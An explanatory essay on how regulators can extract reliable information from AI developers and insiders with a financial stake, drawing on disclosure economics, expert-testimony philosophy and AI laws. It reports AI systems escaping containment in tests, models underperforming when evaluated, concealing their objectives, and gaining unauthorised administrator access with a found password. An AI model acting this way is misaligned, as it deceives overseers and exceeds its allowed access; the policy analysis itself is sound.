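# How policymakers can get reliable information from AI insiders who have a stake in the answer

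## What insiders know, what they gain, and what can be checked

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) need to know what AI systems can do and who has the specialised chips that train and run them. Companies hold most of this information. Developers of the leading models, firms that design and sell the chips, and cloud businesses that rent them out usually learn of a new capability or a suspicious order before any ministry does, and they gain or lose money depending on what ministries conclude. Courts, tax offices and drug regulators have long faced similar problems, and some of their methods can be applied to AI.

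In August 2026 a coalition of Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI to explain how their AI systems had escaped containment during a security test (Rozen, 2026, *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*). OpenAI was given until 24 August to answer 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). A legislator cannot settle that last question by hiring a consultant or trying the public product. The answer, if there is one, is in OpenAI's records, and OpenAI would prefer it to be no.

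OpenAI is an *interested insider* here, meaning a person or organisation that has relevant knowledge others lack and gains or loses by what the listener concludes. *Private information* is what the insider knows and the policymaker does not. *Bias* is the gap between the decision the insider wants and the one the policymaker would make if fully informed. If a fully informed minister would require 90 days of outside testing before a release and the developer wants 30, the bias is 60 days. A firm that sells testing services might want 150 days, a bias of the same size in the other direction. Bias in this sense does not imply dishonesty, and it varies with the question. For example, a developer that wants a short testing period may have no reason to mislead the government about which foreign hackers are probing its servers.

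Employees also have a stake in the answer. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that many staff at the two companies doubt their strongest internal models can be released safely. These employees know far more than a legislator does, but their shares, careers and public reputations for worrying (or not worrying) may depend on whether the models are judged safe to release.

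### What developers know and governments do not

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reviews the science for governments, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. According to the report, developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, but they don't disclose much of this. Companies have legitimate reasons for some of the secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping models secure, but it can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed data. Outsiders cannot build a copy to find out for themselves, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Companies also run more capable models internally than they offer the public, so tests of the public models can only show the minimum that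 a company's systems can do.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a loop in the law that makes internal models a further difficulty. Whether a statute covers a company depends on facts such as how much computing power it used in training and what its model can do, but the regulator has no authority to demand those facts until it has established that the statute covers the company. With an internal model, the regulator also lacks the evidence that a public release would give outsiders. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act partly address this by requiring large developers to file confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, though the developers write those summaries themselves.

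Nobody, including insiders, knows some of the things governments want to find out. Bengio and colleagues report that test results before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use, and that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. In experiments, some models have performed worse when being evaluated than in other settings. A developer may therefore not know the upper limit of its model's abilities, and a very confident answer is reason for a little suspicion.

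Even when developers know the facts, they may not disclose them. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) cites a theoretical model in which firms know more than the policymaker about a technology's harms and hope to profit from the technology. In the model, the policymaker has trouble getting this information from the firms, and more competition in the market makes it harder. This suggests that policymakers can't rely on competition alone to bring out the facts.

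### Three ways testimony fails

An insider may lie, saying something they believe is false. They may say only true things but select them in a way that misleads. Or they may be sincerely wrong, after years in which their work, pay and colleagues all favoured one view. These can look identical to a listener, and a remedy for one often does nothing about the others.

The law is best equipped to deal with lying. An oath, a false-statement statute or a right to inspect logs makes lying riskier if somebody can later establish the truth. If nobody can, the statement is what economists call cheap talk, meaning that it carries no penalty and cannot be checked.

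The more common complaint about AI companies seems to be that they tell the truth selectively, not that they lie. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States. The experts who brought up companies' control of information mostly described companies withholding it. For example, OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and firms would not say what was in their training data. One interviewee instead described companies picking out examples of responsible use to suggest that regulators need not step in. A penalty for false statements does not cover any of these practices. It helps if the government writes the list of questions itself, in advance, and puts the same list to every developer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*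 (2026) proposes such a list for internal models, covering capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, but acknowledges that developers might disclose nothing beyond what a list requires.

Sincere error is harder to detect than deceit. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, points out that interests can distort an expert's opinion without any intent to deceive. He cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap may have arisen because sponsors paid for studies of the most promising drugs or shelved bad results, or the researchers may have believed what they wrote; the figures can't settle which. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues from psychological evidence that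 expertise offers little protection against bias, because experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

An oath won't expose an honest witness's mistake, and the witness's files may contain the same mistake. Finding it requires testing the witness's claims against a result the witness doesn't control, such as the outcome of a forecast or an experiment designed jointly with an opponent. Judgment by someone with a different employer can also catch some of these mistakes.

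### How far a claim can be checked

The right remedy also depends on what sort of claim the insider is making. The examples below are invented, though most will sound familiar.

| Kind of claim | AI capability | Chip supply | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present fact with records | "Our unreleased model passed 60% of our internal hacking tests." | "We shipped 20,000 AI chips to this distributor last quarter." | Test logs; invoices and customs filings |
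| Present fact without records | "Nobody could get this model to do worse things than we have seen." | "Almost none of those chips have reached buyers barred from having them." | New tests; physical inspection; indirect traces |
| Forecast | "Our next model will run a research project unaided by the end of 2027." | "Chinese factories will double their output of AI chips next year." | The passage of time, if the claim has a date and a number |
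| Effect of a policy | "Mandatory testing would drive AI research abroad." | "Tighter export controls would speed up China's own chip industry." | No single observation; comparison with what would have happened otherwise |

Claims of the first kind are often easy to check given a right of access, but checking them can take more than access to files. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven sources of asymmetry between AI companies and those who request evidence from them. These include expertise, computing power and infrastructure as well as data, documentation and logs. An official who receives the logs of a hacking test needs someone who can read them and perhaps the machines to run the test again.

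A company can truthfully report that it has found nothing when no records exist. For example, people who divert chips to unlawful buyers have good reason not to leave paperwork, and the seller may not have looked for any. Legislators can partly fix this by requiring companies to keep logs or track chips after sale.

Insiders do have an advantage in forecasting, because a developer knows its own plans and its latest internal results. That advantage shrinks when the claim is about a policy's effects. A company may know that it would move a laboratory if a bill passed, but it has no special knowledge of how the whole economy would respond. Mittelsteadt (2023), in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, argues on these grounds against handing AI policy to technologists, who can explain what the systems do but cannot speak with authority on their economic or legal effects. His example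 is a US task force on giving researchers access to computing power. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts, and their 104-page report had only two paragraphs defining the problem, which was economic.

Yet the public mostly hears claims about policy effects. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane and colleagues, 2026) analysed 100 news stories from around four AI policy events between 2023 and 2025. The dominant narratives, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, were about red tape and how "regulation stifles innovation". A given rule may stifle innovation, but claims of this kind are the hardest to check, and the companies' private information is least useful for judging them.

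### Choosing between experts who all have a stake

A legislator who cannot check a claim has to decide whom to believe. Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem. Two apparent experts contradict each other, and the listener has no opinions in the field that he or she could trust to judge between them. Another scientist could test each expert against his or her own knowledge. The novice has to work from the outside, and Goldman lists five sources of evidence:

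- the arguments each expert gives, and how each answers the other's
- agreement from further experts
- appraisals by experts on expertise, including formal credentials
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' past track records

Arguments are of limited help to a novice because many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. The novice can still notice when one side keeps producing rebuttals that the other never answers. This is some evidence of superior knowledge, but Goldman warns that polish and coaching can imitate it, and companies can afford both. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", where they have statistics that the government lacks.

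Counting heads fares worse, for a reason that Goldman sets out in Bayesian terms. Let H be the claim that a model is safe to release, and suppose that two experts, X and Y, both believe it. The odds that the listener gives to H should rise by this factor:

[P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)]

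If Y would be just as likely to agree with X whether or not the model was safe, the second bracket equals 1 and Y adds nothing. The same arithmetic applies to expert testimony, which a shared financial stake weakens further. If a disinterested witness vouches for 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones (my illustrative figures, not Goldman's), her endorsement triples the odds that a model is safe. If an industry witness vouches for 90% of safe models and 80% of unsafe ones, his endorsement multiplies the odds by only 1.125. Ten such industry witnesses, judging independently, multiply the odds by about 3.2, roughly the same as the one disinterested witness. If all ten repeat the position of the same trade association, together they multiply the odds by only 1.125.

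In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. But Coady agrees that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea. That weaker claim is enough for industry testimony, since the ten witnesses in the example add little even when they are independent.

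Credentials show that a person is competent, but they are weak evidence of candour. They also come from inside the field, so if the whole field is biased, its appraisals will be biased in the same direction. Goldman notes that a research community may habitually exaggerate its evidence to win funding. That concern applies both to people who study AI's dangers and to those who sell AI.

Evidence about interests is most useful when exactly one of the two experts has something to gain. Goldman grants that often both do. When nearly every knowledgeable person has a stake, a listener can no longer use this evidence to decide whom to believe, but can still use it to judge which way each witness is likely to lean.

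Track records are the evidence of expertise least affected by an expert's stake in the answer. Goldman gives the example of a prediction that a solar eclipse will be visible in Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130. Only an astronomer can assess it today, but anyone in the street can check it on the day. If an expert is repeatedly right about such things, a novice can verify the expert's knowledge without acquiring it, and a financial stake doesn't change whether the eclipse happened. Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source of evidence. But they are often unavailable, since a juror has no chance to look up a witness's record and many claims about AI come without a date by which to check them.

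### Useful advice and regulatory capture

Policymakers still have reason to listen to companies. Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture by two conditions: a policy outcome goes against the public interest, and industry influence on policymakers caused it. By this definition, successful lobbying for a good rule is not capture, and neither is a bad law that industry did not influence. They also say industry participation can be desirable when it gives regulators technical expertise and a better understanding of what is going on. In practice, that expertise comes mixed with advocacy. The former staffer recalled a hearing where a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on cybercrime, and they offered real expertise along with points that suited the company.

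The study draws on 17 interviews from January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and think-tank and advocacy experts, most of them in the United States. Agenda-setting, or steering discussion towards some problems and away from others, came up as a channel of industry influence in 15 interviews. Advocacy such as lobbying and private meetings came up in 13, influence on academics in 10, and information management (withholding, selective sharing or falsehood) in 9. Deference to the status of industry figures and influence through the media came up in 7 each. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

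These counts show how many experts named each channel, not how much each channel matters. The researchers did not approach anyone then working at a developer of general-purpose models, and the interviews predate much of the current legislation. The order is still informative, because the most frequently named channel influences which questions get asked, and a legislator can receive honest answers to the wrong questions.

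Birhane and colleagues are more alarmed and call the extent of capture an emergency. They found 249 cases fitting capture patterns in the 100 news stories they analyzed. But a pattern in news coverage shows attempted influence, which alone doesn't meet the two-part definition of capture.

Written comments on proposed rules give researchers a rare chance to count what companies submit. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, extracted the citations from 2,664 comments on 40 US federal rule proposals and requests for information that concerned AI. At equal length, university comments contained 2.4 times as many citations as business comments, and those of civil society organisations 2.3 times as many. We would expect the opposite if companies were burying regulators in technical material, and Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments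 alone serve to capture regulators through information. On this point their study agrees with that of Wei and colleagues, in which only one interviewee raised information overload. But the thin sourcing leaves officials with more assertions that they cannot trace. Counting citations also misses claims that a company bases on its own unpublished tests, which may be what the regulator most needs.

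## Disclosure, silence and penalties for lying

Officials often have to act on what a company tells them. How far they can trust it depends on whether the company can support its statements with evidence and on what it loses if it lies. Economists have studied both factors since the early 1980s. In their models, a listener can still learn a little from a biased company's unsupported statement and can sometimes infer everything the company knows from its silence.

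### What an unsupported statement can convey

The standard model of cheap talk comes from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In the model, a sender knows a fact and makes a statement about it that the receiver can't check, with no penalty for lying. The receiver then makes a decision that affects them both.

Suppose the fact is how safe a new AI model is, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. An official decides how freely the developer may release the model, on the same scale, and wants the freedom to equal the safety. The developer always wants 0.1 more freedom than the official does, so the bias is 0.1. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and its own ideal.

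The official cannot rely on a precise number from the developer. If the official took reports at face value, a developer with a model at 0.5 would report 0.6. If the official subtracted 0.1 from every report, the same developer would report 0.7 to cancel out the discount.

Vaguer statements can work. Let the developer say only "low" or "high", with "low" meaning anything below a cutoff c. The official acts on the average of each range, which is c/2 after "low" and (1 + c)/2 after "high". The developer will use the words this way only if, exactly at the cutoff, it doesn't care which one it says. Its ideal decision there, c + 0.1, must therefore lie midway between the official's two decisions:

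c + 0.1 = (1 + 2c)/4, which gives c = 0.3

The official then chooses 0.15 after hearing "low" and 0.65 after hearing "high". A developer whose model is at 0.2 wants a decision of 0.3. Since 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is, the developer truthfully reports "low", even though it wants more freedom and nobody could catch it lying.

Three credible messages are impossible at this bias. The same condition holds at each boundary, so each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Three ranges would need a total width of more than 1.2, but the scale is only 1 long. For a general bias b, the two-message cutoff is 1/2 − 2b, which reaches zero when b is 0.25. At that bias or above, the developer's messages convey no information, and the official does best to ignore them and act at 0.5.

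With no information, the official's average squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083. Hearing only "low" or "high" from the developer reduces it to about 0.031. This is the best case, though, because the model also allows an outcome in which the official ignores whatever the developer says.

Legislators gain nothing by pressing a biased witness for a more exact number if no evidence supports it. When the witness benefits from a high estimate, "low" covers a narrower range than "high", so a statement against the witness's interest is more precise as well as more surprising.

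### Why silence can be bad news

The situation changes if the company has evidence that it can withhold but cannot fake. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) reviews the theory of these "persuasion games", in which sellers give buyers verifiable information to influence the buyers' decisions. Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each published the central argument in 1981.

Suppose a safety test has results from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), all equally likely. The official knows the developer has run it. The developer can publish the true result or keep quiet, and it wants the official to think the result was as high as possible.

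1. If every developer kept quiet, the official would guess the average, 3. Developers with a 4 or a 5 would do better by publishing, so they publish.
2. Silence now comes only from developers with a 1, 2 or 3, and the official guesses 2. Those with a 3 publish.
3. Silence now means a 1 or a 2, and the official guesses 1.5. Those with a 2 publish.
4. Only developers with a 1 are left, and the official reads silence as a 1.

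Economists call this process unraveling. The official doesn't need the power to compel disclosure, only enough suspicion of silence. But the argument depends on there being a worst possible result that the official can infer from silence. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, prove that if possible results have no lower limit, a company trying to look good will not disclose everything. A graded test has a lowest score, but a question such as "how much damage could this model do?" may not have an obvious worst answer.

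### When the company may never have run the test

Now suppose the official thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer never ran the test, and a developer that didn't run it has no way to prove so. Out of 100 developers, 50 have no result, and the official's best guess for each of them is 3. Of the 50 that ran the test, 20 have a 1 or a 2. If those 20 keep quiet, the official's best guess about a silent developer is

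(50 × 3 + 20 × 1.5) ÷ 70 ≈ 2.57

A developer with a score of 3 still publishes, because readers would assume a score of 2.57 if it stayed silent. A developer with a 2 stays silent, so the unraveling stops there. The worst developers can then pass for slightly below average, partly by making those that honestly have nothing to report look worse.

Fewer developers hide their results when the official has less doubt that they ran the test. If the chance that a developer never ran it is below one in six, developers with a 2 publish and only those with a 1 stay silent. Any doubt at all still helps a developer with a 1, because the official then takes silence to mean a better result than that. Even when the chance is one in ten, the official's estimate after silence is about 1.71.

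Hummel and colleagues, building on Ronald Dye's 1985 work, show that this failure is general, and that some information always stays hidden when listeners are unsure whether the sender knows anything. What stays hidden depends on the sender's aims. A company that only wants listeners to think as highly of it as possible hides its worst news. A company whose interests roughly match the listener's reveals very good and very bad news but hides moderately bad news. If that carries over from investors to regulators, a developer that shares the government's fear of catastrophe might report a disaster promptly but not mention a mediocre test result. Hummel and colleagues note that nobody had yet tested this prediction.

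A company can also create the doubt on purpose by not testing. Legislators can remove that excuse by requiring companies to run the test. A weaker duty, to say truthfully whether they ran it, also restores the inference, because a developer that admits to having a result but won't show it is back in the first example, where officials can infer from its silence that the result is a 1. The weaker duty leaves companies free not to test, but an official can still ask why a developer that expected a good result didn't run the test. Under either duty, the government has to name the test, or companies will pick an easy one.

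### How people react to silence in experiments

Unraveling also requires listeners to be suspicious enough, and many aren't. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested the five-result game on 324 people, mostly undergraduates, at a Harvard Business School laboratory. In each of 45 rounds, a computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5. One player, the sender, saw the number and either reported it truthfully or withheld it. The other player then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one. Everyone knew that the sender had the number, so in theory only 1s should have stayed hidden.

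Senders reported more than 90% of the 4s and 5s and more than 80% of the 3s, but only 44.5% of the 2s and 11.0% of the 1s. When senders stayed silent, guessers who received no feedback guessed about 2.24 to 2.28 on average, so a sender with a 2 did slightly better by not reporting it. Senders' stated beliefs about the guesses were accurate on average. In another version with ten numbers and 84 people, guesses after silence averaged 3.42, while the hidden numbers averaged 2.62.

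Jin and colleagues estimate that most guessers were close to either fully sceptical or fully naive, rather than all being a little too trusting. Guessers earned roughly 9% to 13% less than the best payoff available to them, a range that includes a task with stakes ten times higher. Experience as a sender didn't eliminate the mistake, which also appeared in groups where people switched between sending and guessing.

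Feedback helped. When players learned the true number after every round, the average guess after silence fell to 1.90, and senders moved towards hiding only the worst numbers. Summary feedback, which showed how often senders had reported each number over the whole session, worked much more slowly. Regulators rarely get even that, because they may never find out what a silent developer was hiding. They can get a little feedback by keeping a list of the questions a company declined to answer and checking it whenever a leak, lawsuit or later filing reveals the facts.

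Compulsory disclosure avoids the problem of suspicion, but it helps only if people use the information. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) asked 330 online participants to judge skin images for cancer, decide on loan applications and spot fake hotel reviews. On each of 30 problems, participants could answer for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, 3, 6 or 9 of the ten systems were bad.

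Some participants saw no information about the systems. Others saw an accuracy label, on which all the good systems and a third of the bad ones scored high. When the pool had three bad systems, seven of the eight high-scoring systems were good, but when it had nine, only one of the four was.

Participants who saw the label chose better systems but didn't hand over more problems. Each correct answer earned 30 coins, and these participants earned 36 more coins per ten problems when three systems were bad and 24 more when six were. With nine bad systems, the gain was 8 coins, too small to distinguish from chance. Another group faced nine bad systems but also saw a second label that identified the good one with certainty. This group earned far more, yet handed over only 57.7% of the problems.

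The experimenters imposed the labels, so the study can't show what companies would choose to disclose. For a government deciding which disclosures to require, it suggests that a test some unsafe models pass can still help when 60% of models are unsafe, but helps little when 90% are.

### What a penalty adds

Penalties for lying mean that a company's statements are no longer just cheap talk, because a lie can cost it money. Suppose a lie is worth G to a company, the probability that someone proves it is p, and the penalty is F. Lying is unprofitable when p × F is greater than G. If the chance of proof is one in ten, a $1 million fine makes a lie unprofitable only if the lie is worth less than $100,000. Legislators can raise F, but they can also raise p by requiring companies to keep logs, which is often cheaper.

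Sworn testimony makes individuals personally liable for lying. In the United States, perjury carries up to five years in prison, as does knowingly making false statements in a congressional investigation, even without an oath. That threat may deter an executive more than a fine deters a company. But perjury is narrowly defined. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer had asked a film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The producer answered truthfully that his company had once had one, but didn't mention that he had had one himself. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a literally true answer isn't perjury, even if the witness means to mislead, and that the questioner is responsible for following up. An oath therefore works best when the questions have yes-or-no answers and the questioner notices if the witness answers a different question.

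### Anthropic's prospectus as testimony

A company that sells shares to the public faces a different threat. Hummel and colleagues treat managers' announcements as hard evidence because US securities law (Rule 10b-5) can penalise a firm for announcements that aren't made in good faith. Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October 2026, and 93 of its 335 pages concern risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

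Much of what Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus matches what it already says in public, including about the danger AI poses to humanity. It warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

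The warning is less informative than the legal threat behind it might suggest. The company's usual bias is reversed in a risk section, because a warning protects it if investors later sue. Its lawyers therefore have reason to list dangers they consider remote. It would also be hard to prove that a sentence about what AI "could" do was false. Amodei's range commits him to more, although he faced no comparable legal threat when he gave it.

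The admissions about Anthropic's own work are better evidence. The company told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are (how closely they pursue the aims their developer intended) "may decline as a result". It also wrote that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Officials should remember these passages when reading the company's reassurances elsewhere, because a developer whose measurements are getting worse can sincerely believe a reassurance that is false.

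Statements about past events are the most valuable, since someone with access could prove them false. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and reached an individual's personal information. The company said it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. The value of that statement depends on how hard the company looked, which a committee could ask it to explain.

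It could also check whether each risk that the section says "could" occur has already occurred. In the *Alphabet* securities litigation (2021), a US appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has occurred.

### The rules in California, New York and the European Union

Two American states, California and New York, have written false-statement rules for AI developers. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's governor signed a heavily amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table draws on the text of SB 53 archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the EU AI Act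 with its code of practice for general-purpose models.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | Ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Same ban | Fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the European Commission's requests |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours | Serious incidents at any stage of a model's life |
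| Models used internally | Summary of risk assessments every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | The same, but the state must agree to any other schedule | High-level safety framework; detailed reports only once a model is on the market |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

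Both state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They define a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Because they ban misleading statements as well as false ones, they could cover some half-truths that perjury law does not. Both exempt statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

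The American fines are small. A "large" developer under these laws has annual revenue above $500 million, and at that threshold $1 million is about 18 hours of revenue. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion. Both states started with higher fines. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million, and a California State Assembly bill analysis says that California reduced its own from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption. Smaller developers of frontier models are also banned from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but the clauses that set the fines for doing so cover only large developers.

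The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it sounds. Under SB 53 a "critical safety incident" needs one of the following:

- death or injury from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from loss of control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

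Based on Anthropic's account, the unauthorised access it disclosed in its prospectus probably fits none of these. A developer could therefore disclose such an event to investors without having to report it to the state. New York uses the same definition, but its 72-hour deadline is harder to postpone because the clock can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even without a formal finding.

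A reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a LessWrong post, objected in a comment that banning misleading statements about catastrophic risk encourages companies to say nothing about it. The law's good-faith exemption weakens this objection, as does its requirement that large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. But the objection is reasonable for voluntary statements, such as interviews and blog posts. Companies would gain little from silence if listeners treated it as bad news, but the laboratory results suggest that many listeners don't.

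Both state laws may also face federal opposition. A December 2025 executive order told US agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

### Models that never leave the company

These rules are weakest for models that a company uses only internally. Both states define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so an internal model triggers no public report. A developer must describe how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out. The regulator receives summaries without the underlying test data and has no independent means of verifying them. (California also protects some employees who report dangers.)

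A company's assessment of a model can quickly go out of date. *Internal Deployment Gaps* gives the example of a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be able to do much more, but the company decides whether any single change was large enough to report. European regulators would learn of a serious incident with such a model, but the company doesn't have to give them a detailed account of its abilities until it puts the model on the market.

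The wording also leaves a gap, because both states ask for a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, and a developer that made no assessment has nothing to summarise. The published safety frameworks partly fix this. A large developer must write one that explains how it assesses risks from internal use, and can be fined for not following it. In effect, the company sets its own duty to test. A regulator can list the tests that a company commits to in its framework and ask every quarter which of them the company ran. New York's law lets the new oversight office consider additional reporting requirements, so the office could try to require companies to answer.

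### Making providers prove compliance

Under all these laws, the government has to show that a company broke the rules, using evidence that is mostly in the company's hands. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies should instead have to show that they comply. A provider pays a fee to enter the market and picks a licence from a menu. Each licence sets how much the provider can earn based on how its model performs on test data. The regulator designs the menu so that a provider that breaks the rules can't expect to recover the fee under any licence, while a compliant provider can expect to profit under at least one.

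For example, using invented numbers, suppose a model must make errors on fewer than 10% of cases. The entry fee is 9, and the licence pays 10 if the model gets a randomly drawn case right and nothing otherwise. A provider with a 5% error rate expects to receive 9.5 and enters, while one with a 20% error rate expects 8 and stays out. The regulator doesn't have to ask for their error rates, because each provider uses its private information when deciding whether to pay the fee.

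Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu exists only if, roughly, any random mixture of models that break the rule also breaks it. The set of failing results must also include its own boundary. Suppose a rule requires at least 60% accuracy for each of two groups of people. One model scores 90% on the first group and 40% on the second, and another scores the reverse, so both fail. A provider that switches between them at random scores 65% on both groups and passes. No menu works for this rule, because the expected payout for the mixture is the average of the payouts for the two models. Any licence that rewards a provider scoring 65% on both groups must also reward at least one of the failing models.

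Real regulation is often a checklist where failing any one item means failing overall, and such rules usually don't meet the condition. A regulator can tighten a rule until it does, but then some providers that met the original rule will stay out of the market.

The scheme also assumes that providers know how good their models are and act on expected profit. It needs test data that reflect how the model behaves in use. Such data are reasonable to expect for loan decisions, where errors are common enough to count. They are much harder to get for catastrophic risks, which may never show up in a test sample, and for models that can tell when someone is testing them.

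## Questioning several insiders whose interests differ

Legislative committees often invite a company and one of its critics to the same hearing, expecting each to bring up what the other leaves out. Economists have found that a second witness can help a lot, even one as biased as the first, but mainly if the two want to push the decision in different directions and both know the facts. In AI policy, a company's opponents usually lack its private information, and those who have it usually work for the company.

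### Witnesses who can produce evidence

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competing parties with verifiable evidence will between them reveal everything relevant, and found that this depends on how informed and skeptical the official is. An official who knows what evidence should exist, knows what each party wants and treats silence as bad news may not need a second witness, because a single company's silence is revealing enough, as with the developer whose refusal to publish revealed its score of 1. If the official lacks that knowledge or skepticism, competition between witnesses doesn't generally make up for it.

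Questioning several insiders leads an official to the right decision if their interests are sufficiently opposed. For every wrong decision the official might make, at least one party must prefer the decision that full information would lead to, and that party must have the evidence to bring it about. In the earlier example, a fully informed minister would require 90 days of testing, the developer wants 30 and a firm that sells testing wants 150. Suppose the minister believes every document and never wonders what is missing. If the documents so far point to 60 days, the testing firm would prefer 90 and will produce more evidence of danger. If they point to 120, the developer would prefer 90 and will produce evidence of safety. The only requirement that neither side gains by correcting is 90 days.

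Suppose the testing firm is replaced by a second developer, which wants 40 days. If the documents point to 60 days but the right number is 90, both developers would rather leave the minister at 60 than see the number rise. The minister would then still be wrong by 30 days after hearing from two competitors.

Competition between the parties also works when the official is trying to serve their interests. Any decision made without all the evidence then leaves at least one party worse off than a fully informed decision would, so that party has reason to speak up. In other cases, according to Milgrom and Roberts, the official needs both competing witnesses and scepticism about what they say.

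### Witnesses who can offer only their word

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, studied the harder case in which experts know the truth but can't prove it. The official consults two of them, one after the other. Consulting both is always better than consulting one if they are biased in opposite directions, but never better if they are biased in the same direction.

The cheap-talk example from the previous section shows why. In that example, the developer always wanted 0.1 more freedom than the official did, on a scale from 0 to 1. From the developer's word alone, the official could learn only whether the model's safety was below or above 0.3, which left an average squared error of about 0.031.

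Add a critic who also knows how safe the model is but always wants 0.1 less freedom than the official does. Each witness may say only "low" or "high". The following arrangement gives neither a reason to deviate:

| Safety of the model | Developer says | Critic says | Official chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Low | Low | 0.1 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | High | Low | 0.5 |
| Above 0.8 | High | High | 0.9 |

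At 0.2 the developer wants 0.3, which is midway between 0.1 and 0.5, so it doesn't care which word it uses. At 0.8 the critic wants 0.7, which is midway between 0.5 and 0.9, so it doesn't care either. The average squared error falls to about 0.019. When the witnesses disagree in the expected way, which happens 60% of the time, the official learns only that the model is between 0.2 and 0.8. Statements that go against a witness's interest, such as a critic's admission that a model is safe, are the most useful.

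A second developer with the same bias wouldn't help, because it has no reason to correct the first one's exaggerations.

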